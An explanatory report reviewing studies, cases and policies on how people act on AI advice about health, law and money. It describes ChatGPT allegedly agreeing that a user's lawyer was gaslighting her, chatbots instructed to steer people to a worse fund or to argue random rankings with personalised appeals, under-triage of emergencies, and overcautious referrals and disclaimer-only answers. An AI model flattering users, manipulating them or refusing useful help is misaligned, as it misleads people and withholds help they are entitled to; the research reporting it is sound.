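Another British trial seems to point the opposite way. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 2,302 people, chosen to represent the national population and led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing a health, work or relationship problem of their own with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. The figure was 73.0% among those who had discussed health.

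In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same. Much of the headline figure may therefore reflect people's tendency to tell researchers that they followed friendly suggestions. The 16-point difference between the groups better indicates what discussing a problem adds, although the comparison is imperfect because trying a new recipe takes less resolve than changing how one sleeps.

Luettgau and colleagues also had AI graders rate how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming the advised actions were. People reported following high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and the rate did not clearly fall as the stakes rose. The researchers suspect that users fail to adjust their reliance to the risk, which may be right but does not follow from these figures. Following high-stakes advice as often as other advice is not a mistake if it is equally sound. Only 0.09% of the model's messages were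 potentially harmful, they were no more common when the stakes were high, and a filter removed them before anyone read them. Most of the problems were also fairly ordinary, and the researchers had not recruited people who were ill.

Giving the model participants' questionnaire answers and personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. This effect is small, but the model had far less information about these people than an assistant connected to years of medical records would have.

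The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight afterwards, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice reported more improvement than those who did not, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies, so the reason may simply be that motivated people are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Well-being is also a crude measure of a medical decision, since someone who has a lump examined may be right to do so and still be no happier two weeks later.

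### How both results can be true

The two trials measured different things. Suppose the assistant tells the roofer to avoid heavy lifting, eat more fibre and go to hospital if the lump becomes hard and painful. The roofer eats more fibre and forgets the rest. The roofer could honestly answer yes when Luettgau and colleagues asked about following the advice. But Bean and colleagues would have recorded a failure if the lump in their scenario was already hard, because the roofer did not choose to go to hospital.

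People discussing their own lives can also steer the conversation towards suggestions they already like, which participants in Bean's trial could hardly do with a stranger's symptoms. An assistant also has more chance to persuade someone during 20 minutes on one problem than in a single exchange, which was all that Bean's trial required. However, Bean and colleagues saw every choice as people made it, while Luettgau and colleagues relied on people to remember what they had done and to admit it if they had done nothing.

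Neither trial observed anyone's actual medical care, so the Sichuan hospital trial remains the better evidence that assistants can change treatment.

### Can patients tell a bad answer from a good one?

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024, later published in *NEJM AI*) tested whether lay readers notice inaccurate medical answers. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the model's answers as high in 56% of cases and low in 44%. Three groups of about 100 people then rated a mixture of doctors' answers and accurate and inaccurate AI answers.

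In the first experiment, participants tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing, but were fairly confident whether they were right or wrong. Another group, who were not told the source, rated the accurate AI answers as more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate AI answers about the same as the doctors'. They also said they would be about as likely to act on the inaccurate AI answers as on the doctors', including by seeking medical attention they did not need.

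The comparison somewhat favored the AI because the doctors' replies were hurried forum posts, some with spelling mistakes and garbled openings. The label "low accuracy" also covered answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate. Relative to the doctors' replies, readers rated the AI's accurate answers higher than its inaccurate ones, which suggests that they noticed some of the difference, but they had no sign that would have made them reject a bad answer.

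The model was an early one, but *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small study, suggests a similar conclusion. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written as a patient would ask them. The physicians rated the models clearly differently on accuracy, completeness and urgency, while the laypeople liked all three about equally. The ten laypeople, mostly young and European, are too few to establish much on their own.

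Other experiments suggest that patients are more cautious. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports studies in which people had less intention of following a chatbot's advice than a physician's. It also notes that this research relies largely on what people say they would do.

### How often do assistants miss an emergency?

One user told PBS that ChatGPT will "let me know if something's serious or not" before she books an appointment. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well the health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026 performs triage, which means judging how urgently patients need care. They wrote 60 case descriptions and gave the assistant 16 versions of each, changing details such as the patient's race and sex. In 33 of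 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department immediately.

Those 64 responses came from only two medical problems, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When the researchers tested the assistant on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it made no such error in 128 responses. It seems to struggle with emergencies that are still developing. It was also overcautious, recommending a doctor in 64.8% of cases that could have been managed at home, mostly for a routine visit.

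The asthma answers show that accurate facts can still make bad guidance. In one, the assistant correctly said that the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of failing to breathe adequately. It then weighed this against the fact that the patient could still speak in full sentences, which was true but not a good reason to wait.

Reassurance from others could also sway the assistant. In borderline cases, 13.3% of recommendations changed when the description said that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Nearly all of these stayed within the range that the doctors considered acceptable. A stranger failure involved a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT showed a link to a crisis line in all 16 versions of his case that described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 that added normal blood results.

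The 51.6% figure does not measure how often ChatGPT misses real emergencies, because Ramaswamy and colleagues required it to answer with one of four letters and did not allow it to ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and varied the format. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in Australia, where they work.

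| Format for the four emergency descriptions | Under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 17% |
| Message in a patient's words, answer by letter | 21% |
| Message in a patient's words, answer in prose | 50% |

Every error in the prose answers was a recommendation to see a doctor the same day, which the graders had to place in the "24 to 48 hours" category. These errors make the prose answers look worst, but the format could also favor prose. On a different asthma case that the researchers had prepared themselves, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when it could answer in prose, but never picked the letter for an emergency in 25 attempts.

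Fraile Navarro and colleagues add that 60% of the prose answers made going to hospital depend on something the patient should check or report. They regard this as normal for a conversation, and it is, but it also leaves the hardest step to the patient. "Go to the emergency department if you are struggling to speak" is sound information, but it protects only patients who remember to check, judge their breathing correctly and then go.

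More recent models still differ a good deal in how often they under-triage, or recommend less urgent care than a patient needs. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on patients' questions about breathing and lung problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. For high-risk questions, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of care in 89% of responses and generally recognised emergencies. However, half of the cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everybody to hospital would have scored 50%.

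These tests involve only models. They can show that an assistant would give a particular patient bad guidance, but not that the patient would follow it. A patient who cannot breathe, for example, may well call an ambulance regardless of the assistant's advice.

### Skipped visits and better-prepared ones

Some people say they have skipped visits to a healthcare provider after consulting an assistant. Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 American adults in late 2025 with West Health, a group of non-profit organisations, and estimated that about 14 million had done so. Neither sponsor sells an assistant. The question, printed in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, asked whether people had not seen a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of what AI told them.

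Fourteen million is about one in twenty American adults. FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions* reports the result as 14% of the people polled, but 14% of all adults would be more than 35 million, so the percentage presumably refers to people who had used AI for health.

The survey asks people what they would have done without the assistant, which few can know. According to HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026), 27% of recent users had turned to AI partly because they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% because they could not. Many of them might not have seen a doctor anyway. The survey also counts all skipped visits the same way, although skipping one saves time and money for someone who learns that a cold will pass and may be fatal for someone who mistakes chest pain for indigestion.

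Many people report the opposite effect. In the same survey, 22% believed AI had helped them identify a concern sooner, and 46% felt more confident when talking to a medical professional. Yet only 4% of those who used AI for health information strongly trusted its accuracy.

A Google trial with 802 American adults tested how well two chatbots built on the same model prepared people for a doctor's appointment (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*). The plain chatbot answered health questions and was instructed not to give medical advice, diagnoses or treatment recommendations. The structured one followed a set procedure in which it asked about the person's symptoms and history, explained what the doctor was likely to do, answered questions and listed topics to raise. Among people who used the structured chatbot,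 73.8% felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain one. Independent clinicians, who did not know which chatbot each person had used, judged 67.2% of the structured sessions comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the plain ones.

This is evidence that an assistant can help more by leading the conversation, without choosing a treatment for anyone. It is weaker evidence about decisions, because every group had an assistant, only 79 survey responses came from the plain version, and Tan and colleagues did not measure what patients and doctors decided. The clinicians' ratings were not significantly correlated with the participants' own, so feeling prepared is a poor guide to how good the preparation was. A list of questions also influences a short appointment by determining what the patient will spend the time on, though the doctor can add whatever the list has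 missed.

### What single cases can prove

Bean and colleagues note that people now commonly describe using a language model to diagnose themselves. In one of the best-known cases, reported by the American television programme *Today* in 2023, a boy had seen 17 doctors over three years for chronic pain. His mother entered the notes from his scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue keeps the spinal cord from moving freely. A neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis. This is close to the ideal for an information-only role, because the assistant suggested a possibility and a specialist made the decision.

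Doctors have also documented harm. A 2024 report in the journal *Wiener klinische Wochenschrift* describes a man who relied on ChatGPT's mistaken explanation of his symptoms and reached hospital late with a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain that often precedes a stroke. Such reports show that harm is possible and how it came about, but not how common it is, because nobody publishes uneventful cases. Laboratory tests do not measure how common harm is either. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites an experiment in which evaluators agreed that only 31% of ChatGPT's answers to incomplete descriptions of symptoms were correct, but notes that the experiment did not count actual misdiagnoses or delays.

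In 2025, Audrey Eichenberger and two colleagues in Seattle published the case that bears most directly on information without advice. A 60-year-old man had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and ate for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and stayed for three weeks while doctors treated him for bromide poisoning.

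The doctors never saw his conversation, so they could not establish what ChatGPT had told him or whether he had ignored a warning. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a statement that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the answer would have been useful to someone treating a hot tub. Asking what the substitute was for would probably have revealed the danger.

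## What happens to legal and financial decisions?

An assistant's answer can lead to action more directly in law and finance than in medicine, because people can sue a landlord, sign a settlement or buy shares without asking a professional, while a patient cannot have an operation unless a surgeon agrees. Most of the experiments in these two fields use other people's disputes or very small sums of money, so they are better evidence of how answers sway people than of what happens in real cases.

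### Would people act on a model's legal advice?

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) gave 100 people in Britain 18 short legal problems about traffic, planning and property, each with a one-paragraph answer. GPT-4o wrote half of the answers each person saw, and lawyers wrote the rest. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9. Those who did not know the source gave the model's answers an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' answers 6.74. In a second experiment with 78 new participants, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. Both differences are small but unlikely to be due to chance.

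Participants who knew the source rated the model and the lawyers almost equally, at 7.42 and 7.30. The label seems to have raised the lawyers' ratings more than it lowered the model's, perhaps because people felt they ought to trust a lawyer. In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell the model's answers from the lawyers'. Given one of each, they would have picked out the lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

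Schneiders and colleagues offer two explanations for the preference. Participants may have mistaken difficult prose for expertise, since the model's answers scored 72 on a reading-difficulty scale that rises with longer words and sentences, while the lawyers' answers scored 57. Models also tend to sound certain, while lawyers hedge because they can lose their reputation or face a negligence claim. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them. The preference could also be due to the model's answers being shorter, or to the personal styles of the three lawyers who wrote all the others.

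Nobody checked whether the advice was accurate, so the ratings do not show over-reliance. In one worrying printed example, though, a homeowner wanted a coloured metal fence, but the council had refused permission and insisted on plain timber. The model treated the refusal as settled and advised the homeowner to comply. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that its colour and material matter only in special cases, such as conservation areas and listed buildings. Someone who read only the model's answer might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

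### What people leave out, and what they check

People leave out important facts when they describe legal problems, just as they leave out symptoms. In a pilot study for *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal assistants, 16 undergraduates read about real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each and then wrote to an assistant from memory, as if they were the plaintiff. The eight law students included 86.6% of the key facts and the other eight included 68.1%, though their messages were nearly as long. The study is very small, and people remember their own disputes better than a stranger's. But they may still leave out a fact they remember if they don't know that it matters. A tenant may not think to mention that the landlord agreed to the dog in conversation but not in writing.

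In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied whether people check an assistant's answers, using 153 Reddit posts by people who had consulted one about their own legal matter. Only 17.3% of the posts mentioned checking the answer against another model, an authoritative source or a professional. In 19.6%, the writer asked other Reddit users to assess the answer before taking the next step. Owens and colleagues conclude that most people acted because the answer sounded like it came from a lawyer and reassured them. The posts can't establish this, because someone who writes about getting a deposit back has little reason to mention that they looked up the statute.

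In 77% of the posts, people had the assistant draft a document, such as a letter or a court filing. One user reported that a landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving a formal letter that cited the law. Such a letter may work even if it gets the law wrong, so the sender can't infer much from its success about whether the assistant was right. Users reported a good outcome in 50.0% of disputes with a person who had no lawyer and 25.8% of disputes with a person who had one. This difference is consistent with letters working partly because recipients can't check them. But there were only 49 such disputes, people may hire lawyers for the harder ones, and winners are more likely to post.

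### Two cases that reached court

Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024 and later doubted the terms. Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* recounts that her lawyer told her she had signed away further claims and that the case could not be reopened. According to the insurer's complaint, as summarised in Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*, she uploaded a letter from the lawyer to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted", and ChatGPT allegedly confirmed that she was. She fired her lawyers and asked the court to reopen the case, which it refused to do in February 2025. According to *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (Bayles, 2026), she filed about four dozen documents in just over a year and brought a new suit.

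Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) reports that this account of ChatGPT's role comes from a company suing OpenAI, so it may be one-sided. Dela Torre was also unhappy with the settlement before she asked, and might have gone to court anyway. But if the account is accurate, the influence was undue, because a professional had given her the right answer and she abandoned it. She asked about her lawyer's honesty rather than the law, and a model that tends to agree with its users is especially likely to answer such a question badly.

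QLS Proctor's *The price of 'free' legal advice* (2026) reports that Delaware's Court of Chancery found in March 2026 that Krafton, a South Korean games company, had breached an acquisition agreement. Krafton had fired the leaders of a studio it had bought for $500 million, following a strategy from ChatGPT rather than its lawyers. Because Krafton is a large company, the case is weak evidence about people who can't afford legal advice. But it does show that having lawyers doesn't protect clients who prefer an assistant's plan.

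### A chatbot told to promote the worse fund

Influence on an investment decision is usually hard to judge because nobody knows in advance which investment will do best. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by designing a choice with a right answer. Participants received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how much to invest. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index and differed only in their fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%.

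Someone who invests 50 units each time keeps (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.68 per payment with fund A and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.68 with fund B, before any growth. Someone who invests 100 keeps 89.18 with A and 91.18 with B. Fund A is better for payments of up to 66 units and fund B for larger ones, because growth multiplies both results equally.

Some participants chose a fund on their own. Others first talked to a chatbot or a human adviser that promoted a randomly selected fund. The table shows the share of participants who chose the better fund.

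| Source of advice | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the participant's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| A professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. Depending on its instructions, the same chatbot could prevent most mistakes or nearly double them. When the researchers asked the model neutrally, it identified the better fund 99% of the time, so the bad advice came from its instructions rather than a lack of ability. Knowing that the bank might profit from their choice did not measurably weaken the chatbot's influence on participants in the bank group. The chatbots swayed people more than advice from other participants did. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors talked to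 a professional.

Financial knowledge gave limited protection. People who invested 67 units or more tended to be more financially literate, and 87.7% of them chose correctly without advice, compared with 48.4% when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund. Some of them may have been following a simple rule, such as avoiding the higher percentage fee, which happened to be right for them but was easy to talk them out of. Among people who invested less, 28.1% chose correctly without advice, compared with 74.4% when the neutral chatbot promoted the better fund.

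The chatbot recommended a fund, so the experiment does not directly test an information-only assistant. Greubel and colleagues found that investors were about 35 percentage points more likely to choose the promoted fund when the adviser, human or AI, made a clear recommendation. That suggests removing recommendations would reduce influence, but the researchers did not randomly assign which investors received a clear recommendation, and advisers may have been clearer when they had a better case. The chatbots discussed fees in about nine out of ten conversations, and an assistant that could only give information might still dwell on whichever fee made its fund look cheap. The stakes were also very low, since choosing the worse fund typically cost a participant a few pence.

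### Arguments fitted to the investor

Most real investment decisions have no provably right answer, and an assistant may know a lot about the person making them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 American investors rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The companies were real but unnamed, and each came with arguments for and against investing. The researchers assigned the model one of the six possible rankings to defend, regardless of what the participant thought.

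The researchers varied two kinds of personalisation separately. With style-based personalisation, the model matched its tone to the participant's personality. With context-based personalisation, it tied its arguments to the participant's job, age, income, household and values. The evidence and the order of the argument stayed the same.

To measure influence, the researchers added up how many places each company sat from its position in the model's ranking, and compared the total before and after the conversation:

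movement towards the AI = distance before − distance after

If an investor ranks three companies B, A, C and the model defends the ranking A, B, C, the positions of A and B each differ by one place, so the distance between the rankings is 2. An investor who adopts the model's ranking has moved by 2. The largest possible movement is 4.

Context-based personalisation raised average movement from 0.98 to 1.48, and the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Style-based personalisation had no reliable effect. People who received the context-based arguments felt more influenced, but they did not rate the model as more correct or trustworthy. They also did not become measurably more willing to buy the model's favourite, so the arguments may have affected their rankings more than they would affect purchases.

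The model's personal arguments probably did not improve decisions by helping participants see which company suited their values, because the ranking it argued for was random. It would have used the same person's age and income to argue for the opposite order, so these details made its case more convincing but no better. 47.1% of participants revised their ranking, even though the model never asked them to and regularly reminded them that the decision was theirs.

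Less experienced investors moved more than experienced ones, by an average of 1.40 against 0.96, but this difference could be due to chance given the number of comparisons. The evidence is stronger that less experienced investors felt more influenced and gained more confidence from the conversation. Experienced investors rated the model higher on moral trust (how ethical and sincere they found it), at 5.46 out of 7 compared with 4.75. If anything, the group that trusted the model's character more followed it less, so a survey of trust would have been a poor way to identify who was being influenced.

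### Would following ordinary guidance leave people better off?

In both finance experiments, researchers told the AI to defend one side. Assistants without such instructions seem to give fairly good financial guidance. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for help with spending and investing. The researchers gave these requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated lifetimes in which people followed its advice. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas many real adults of all ages have very little. They mostly held diversified stock funds and reduced their share of stocks after 45, as standard economic theory recommends.

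The guidance was weaker when circumstances changed. After a job loss, the model's advice was to cut spending sharply, even for people with enough savings to replace some of the lost income. The advice also rarely included rebalancing, which means selling some of the investments that have grown to restore the intended mix. The simulation assumes that everyone follows the guidance for life, and Choukhmane and colleagues did not observe anyone's actual saving, so the results measure the quality of the guidance, not its influence.

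The model often brought up things people had not asked about. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) reports that only 6% of people mentioned liquidity, or how easily they could get at their money, but 83% of the answers did. This is useful because someone who has never heard of liquidity can't ask about it. But the model also brought up particular companies. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* reports that products from the fund company Vanguard appeared in 6% of answers, though fewer than 0.4% of requests mentioned it. Vanguard may be a sensible suggestion, but a beginner who is given only one company's name may not consider others.

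The guidance also depended on who was asking. Requests from less financially literate people led to about 4% less simulated wealth at age 60, and requests from people who had never used AI for financial guidance led to about 6% less. The model recommended fewer stocks when the researchers added "I am a woman" to a request than when they added "I am a man". Lower simulated wealth is not always a worse result, since stocks are risky, and women's longer life expectancy could justify some difference in advice. But a woman who asks cannot tell that the advice rests on an assumption about her, so she cannot correct it.

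### How law and finance differ from medicine

Financial answers are often the easiest to check, because fees and returns are numbers. Anyone with a calculator could have worked out the right choice between the two funds, yet more than a third of people without advice got it wrong. In law, a user can look up whether a statute exists but may not be able to tell whether it applies. The homeowner with the fence could have confirmed that every Act the model cited was real and still not learned that the fence might not need permission. Patients have the same difficulty telling whether a true statement about a disease applies to them.

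Some mistakes come to light much sooner than others. A missed medical emergency can become obvious within hours, and a court can reject a hopeless motion within weeks, though by then the person may have lost their lawyer or missed a deadline. Most bad investments are harder to recognise. Someone who earns 5% a year instead of 6% because of high fees ends up with about a quarter less after 30 years, yet each annual statement may look normal. Rahman and colleagues cite a NerdWallet survey in which nearly a third of Americans who had followed AI's financial advice said it hurt their finances. Some were probably right, but sound investments also lose money in a bad year.

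Medicine has the strongest safeguard against acting on a wrong answer, because a doctor has to prescribe the drug or perform the operation. In the Sichuan hospital trial, the assistant could change treatment only through the doctors. That safeguard does not cover a patient who decides to stay at home, or the man who bought sodium bromide online. In law, few of the people JUSTICE surveyed relied on an assistant alone, but when people represent themselves, the first professional to examine their claim may be the other side's lawyer or a judge. Investors have the least protection. About 40% of Americans have worked with a human financial adviser, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, and the rest can move their savings in a few minutes without anyone reviewing the decision.

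## Do bans on advice and disclaimers prevent undue influence?

When nobody reviews a decision before it takes effect, as with most private investments, users depend on the limits that a company sets for its assistant. The most common limits are a rule against giving professional advice and a disclaimer that an answer may be wrong or is not professional advice. A company may use either to shift legal responsibility onto the user, to tell users something they need to know, or to change what users do. A clause in the terms of service can shift responsibility even if no user reads it, but an unread clause doesn't improve the roofer's judgement.

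### The ban that wasn't new

In a usage policy that took effect on 29 October 2025, OpenAI told users not to use its services for "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Rumours soon spread on LinkedIn that ChatGPT could no longer discuss medicine or law. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied that "model behavior remains unchanged", according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reports that some lawyers celebrated the supposed ban, while ChatGPT continued to draft contracts for anyone who asked.

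The rule was not new either. PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* traces the story to one report by the outlet Nexta and describes an archived copy of the policy from March 2025 that already contained the rule. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* points out that earlier versions had similar lines that did not mention a licence.

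People probably misread the clause because it did not make clear who was providing the advice. A usage policy is a contract with a service's users, so the clause made most sense as a limit on customers who use ChatGPT to advise somebody else. Many readers thought it described what ChatGPT would refuse to write.

The version in force since 20 November 2026 is clearer. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Customers also may not state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials, or automate high-stakes medical, legal or financial actions without human review. A start-up that sold an app telling people whether to have their hernias repaired would need to involve a clinician. The roofer, asking about one hernia for personal reasons,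 breaks no rule and gets the same answer as before.

Anthropic set similar terms for its customers in 2025. When a business uses Claude to give consumers legal, medical, insurance or financial guidance, a qualified professional must review the output before it reaches them, and the business must disclose that it is using AI. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, from the law firm Baker Donelson, treats the two companies' rules as much the same because both call for human oversight in regulated fields. Professional review is a safeguard where it happens, because a competent reviewer can catch slanted answers as well as false ones. But it happens in other companies' products, and tens of millions of people put their questions directly to the assistant, without such review.

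### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to answer. The 2024 draft told the assistant to avoid "regulated advice" and, when a user asked for it, to say that it could not provide it. By February 2025 the rule had what OpenAI calls developer-level authority, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which lists it among the defaults. A business that builds a product on the model can explicitly switch off a rule at that level, but the product's users cannot.

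In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) kept the heading about regulated advice but told the assistant to avoid "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". Whether advice is definitive depends largely on how confident it sounds, rather than on whether the law regulates it. "With your job, repairing it this winter is probably the safer choice" is tailored to the roofer, and a person who said it for a fee might need a licence, but the word "probably" makes it less definitive.

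The same version has an example in which a user asks whether to buy shares in a company called Acme. In the approved answer, the assistant says that it can't give direct financial advice, offers to set out the cases for and against buying, and suggests speaking to a licensed professional. It also says that broad index funds serve most people's financial goals better than individual stocks do. That is good guidance, but it is also a recommendation, so despite the disclaimer, a beginner learns what a cautious adviser would say.

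OpenAI marked another answer as a violation because it contained almost nothing except a disclaimer. In that answer, the assistant says it is not a licensed adviser, mentions goals and risk tolerance, and stops. OpenAI also considers it unhelpful to refer someone to a professional when they ask for help chopping vegetables on a video call. The assistant should instead tell them that their grip looks loose. But for someone about to use a chainsaw for the first time, the approved answer is a referral to professional guidance. OpenAI evidently wanted more caution as the danger rises, though a beginner with a chainsaw might be safer if the assistant also gave a few specific instructions.

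These rules are targets, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that production models do not fully match the Model Spec, partly because training can lag behind it and cannot cover every situation. The post also restates two commitments that address undue influence more directly than the advice rule does. OpenAI says it will not deliberately make ChatGPT less objective through hidden instructions, and that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue. Keeping both commitments would remove the motive behind sponsored answers, but accidental slants would remain.

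On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced that version of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new one as a way to help models exercise judgement where their instructions don't address a situation. One of its five core values is facilitating human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". The model should also approach questions objectively unless the user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and should not infer one from what the user seems to want to hear. For the roofer who hopes to avoid surgery, this rule is more useful than a ban on recommendations because it addresses which facts the model selects.

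*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that comes close to describing the difference between support and steering. The model may raise overlooked consequences or help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz thinks the new document is similar to the old one in practice, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. An evenly balanced choice about surgery is a difficult case because nothing the assistant might put first is obviously wrong.

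### Where does the law draw the line?

American law has usually allowed people to publish recommendations to the world without a licence. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a man who sold investment newsletters did not need to register as an adviser as long as his advice was impersonal, meaning not tailored to particular clients. He could tell all his subscribers to buy the same share. Bloomberg Government describes a similar case from 1967 about a non-lawyer who had written a bestseller on estate planning. A court convicted him of giving legal advice, but the conviction was later overturned on free-speech grounds.

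On this approach, the law is most concerned with tailoring, while OpenAI's 2025 rule was most concerned with certainty. Software has complicated the distinction between a book and an adviser. In 2014 the South Carolina Supreme Court decided that LegalZoom, a website that prepares legal documents, was not practising law, because it only helped customers complete forms with information they had entered themselves. An AI assistant asks questions, chooses which law to discuss and writes new text for one reader, which looks more like a lawyer's work than like helping someone complete a form.

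It is unclear whether ChatGPT is practising law when it answers legal questions. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that definitions of legal practice often amount to "what lawyers do", and he doubted that Google was practising law when it returned a case in a search. Each American state has its own definition and decides whether to enforce it.

#### Posing as a professional

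Legislators have found it easier to ban false credentials than to define advice. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers from using terms that falsely suggest an AI product has a medical licence, for example by implying that a doctor or nurse operates it. This addresses undue influence that comes from unearned confidence in the source. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, a five-second panel about expert guidance made a chatbot seem more competent, and a claim to be a doctor would presumably have a larger effect. But the law doesn't affect most of an assistant's authority, which comes largely from fluent, detailed answers. In the puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI claimed no credentials but persuaded more people than human advisers did.

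Other states restrict the service itself. Baker Donelson explains that a 2025 Illinois law prohibits AI therapy unless a licensed professional delivers it, and stops chatbots from making independent treatment recommendations or holding therapeutic conversations without a clinician's oversight. Nevada and Utah also prohibit or strictly regulate therapy by chatbot. A developer in Illinois cannot avoid the law by rephrasing a recommendation as a fact, because the rule depends on what people use the product for. But someone who cannot find or afford a therapist may lose a conversation that would have helped.

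California's Assembly Bill 3030, from 2025, requires AI-generated patient communications that contain clinical information to carry a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human. The requirement does not apply if a licensed professional has read and approved the message. A clinic can therefore either have a doctor check a message or add a notice that no doctor has. These protect patients in very different ways, and whether it is sensible for the law to treat them as alternatives depends on what the notice achieves.

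#### Software as a medical device

In the United States, software intended for diagnosing or treating disease can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration regulates. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must give its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the reasons for the recommendations independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software. The exclusion does not cover software that gives recommendations to patients, since few patients can examine the reasons as a doctor would.

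The FDA's 2022 guidance also treated a list of options more leniently than a single directive, much as an information-only rule does. In January 2026, the agency relaxed this distinction for cases when only one option is clinically appropriate. That seems reasonable, because adding inferior treatments to a list does not make anyone's decision freer. Marty Makary, the commissioner who announced the change, said software that simply provides information would not need FDA regulation.

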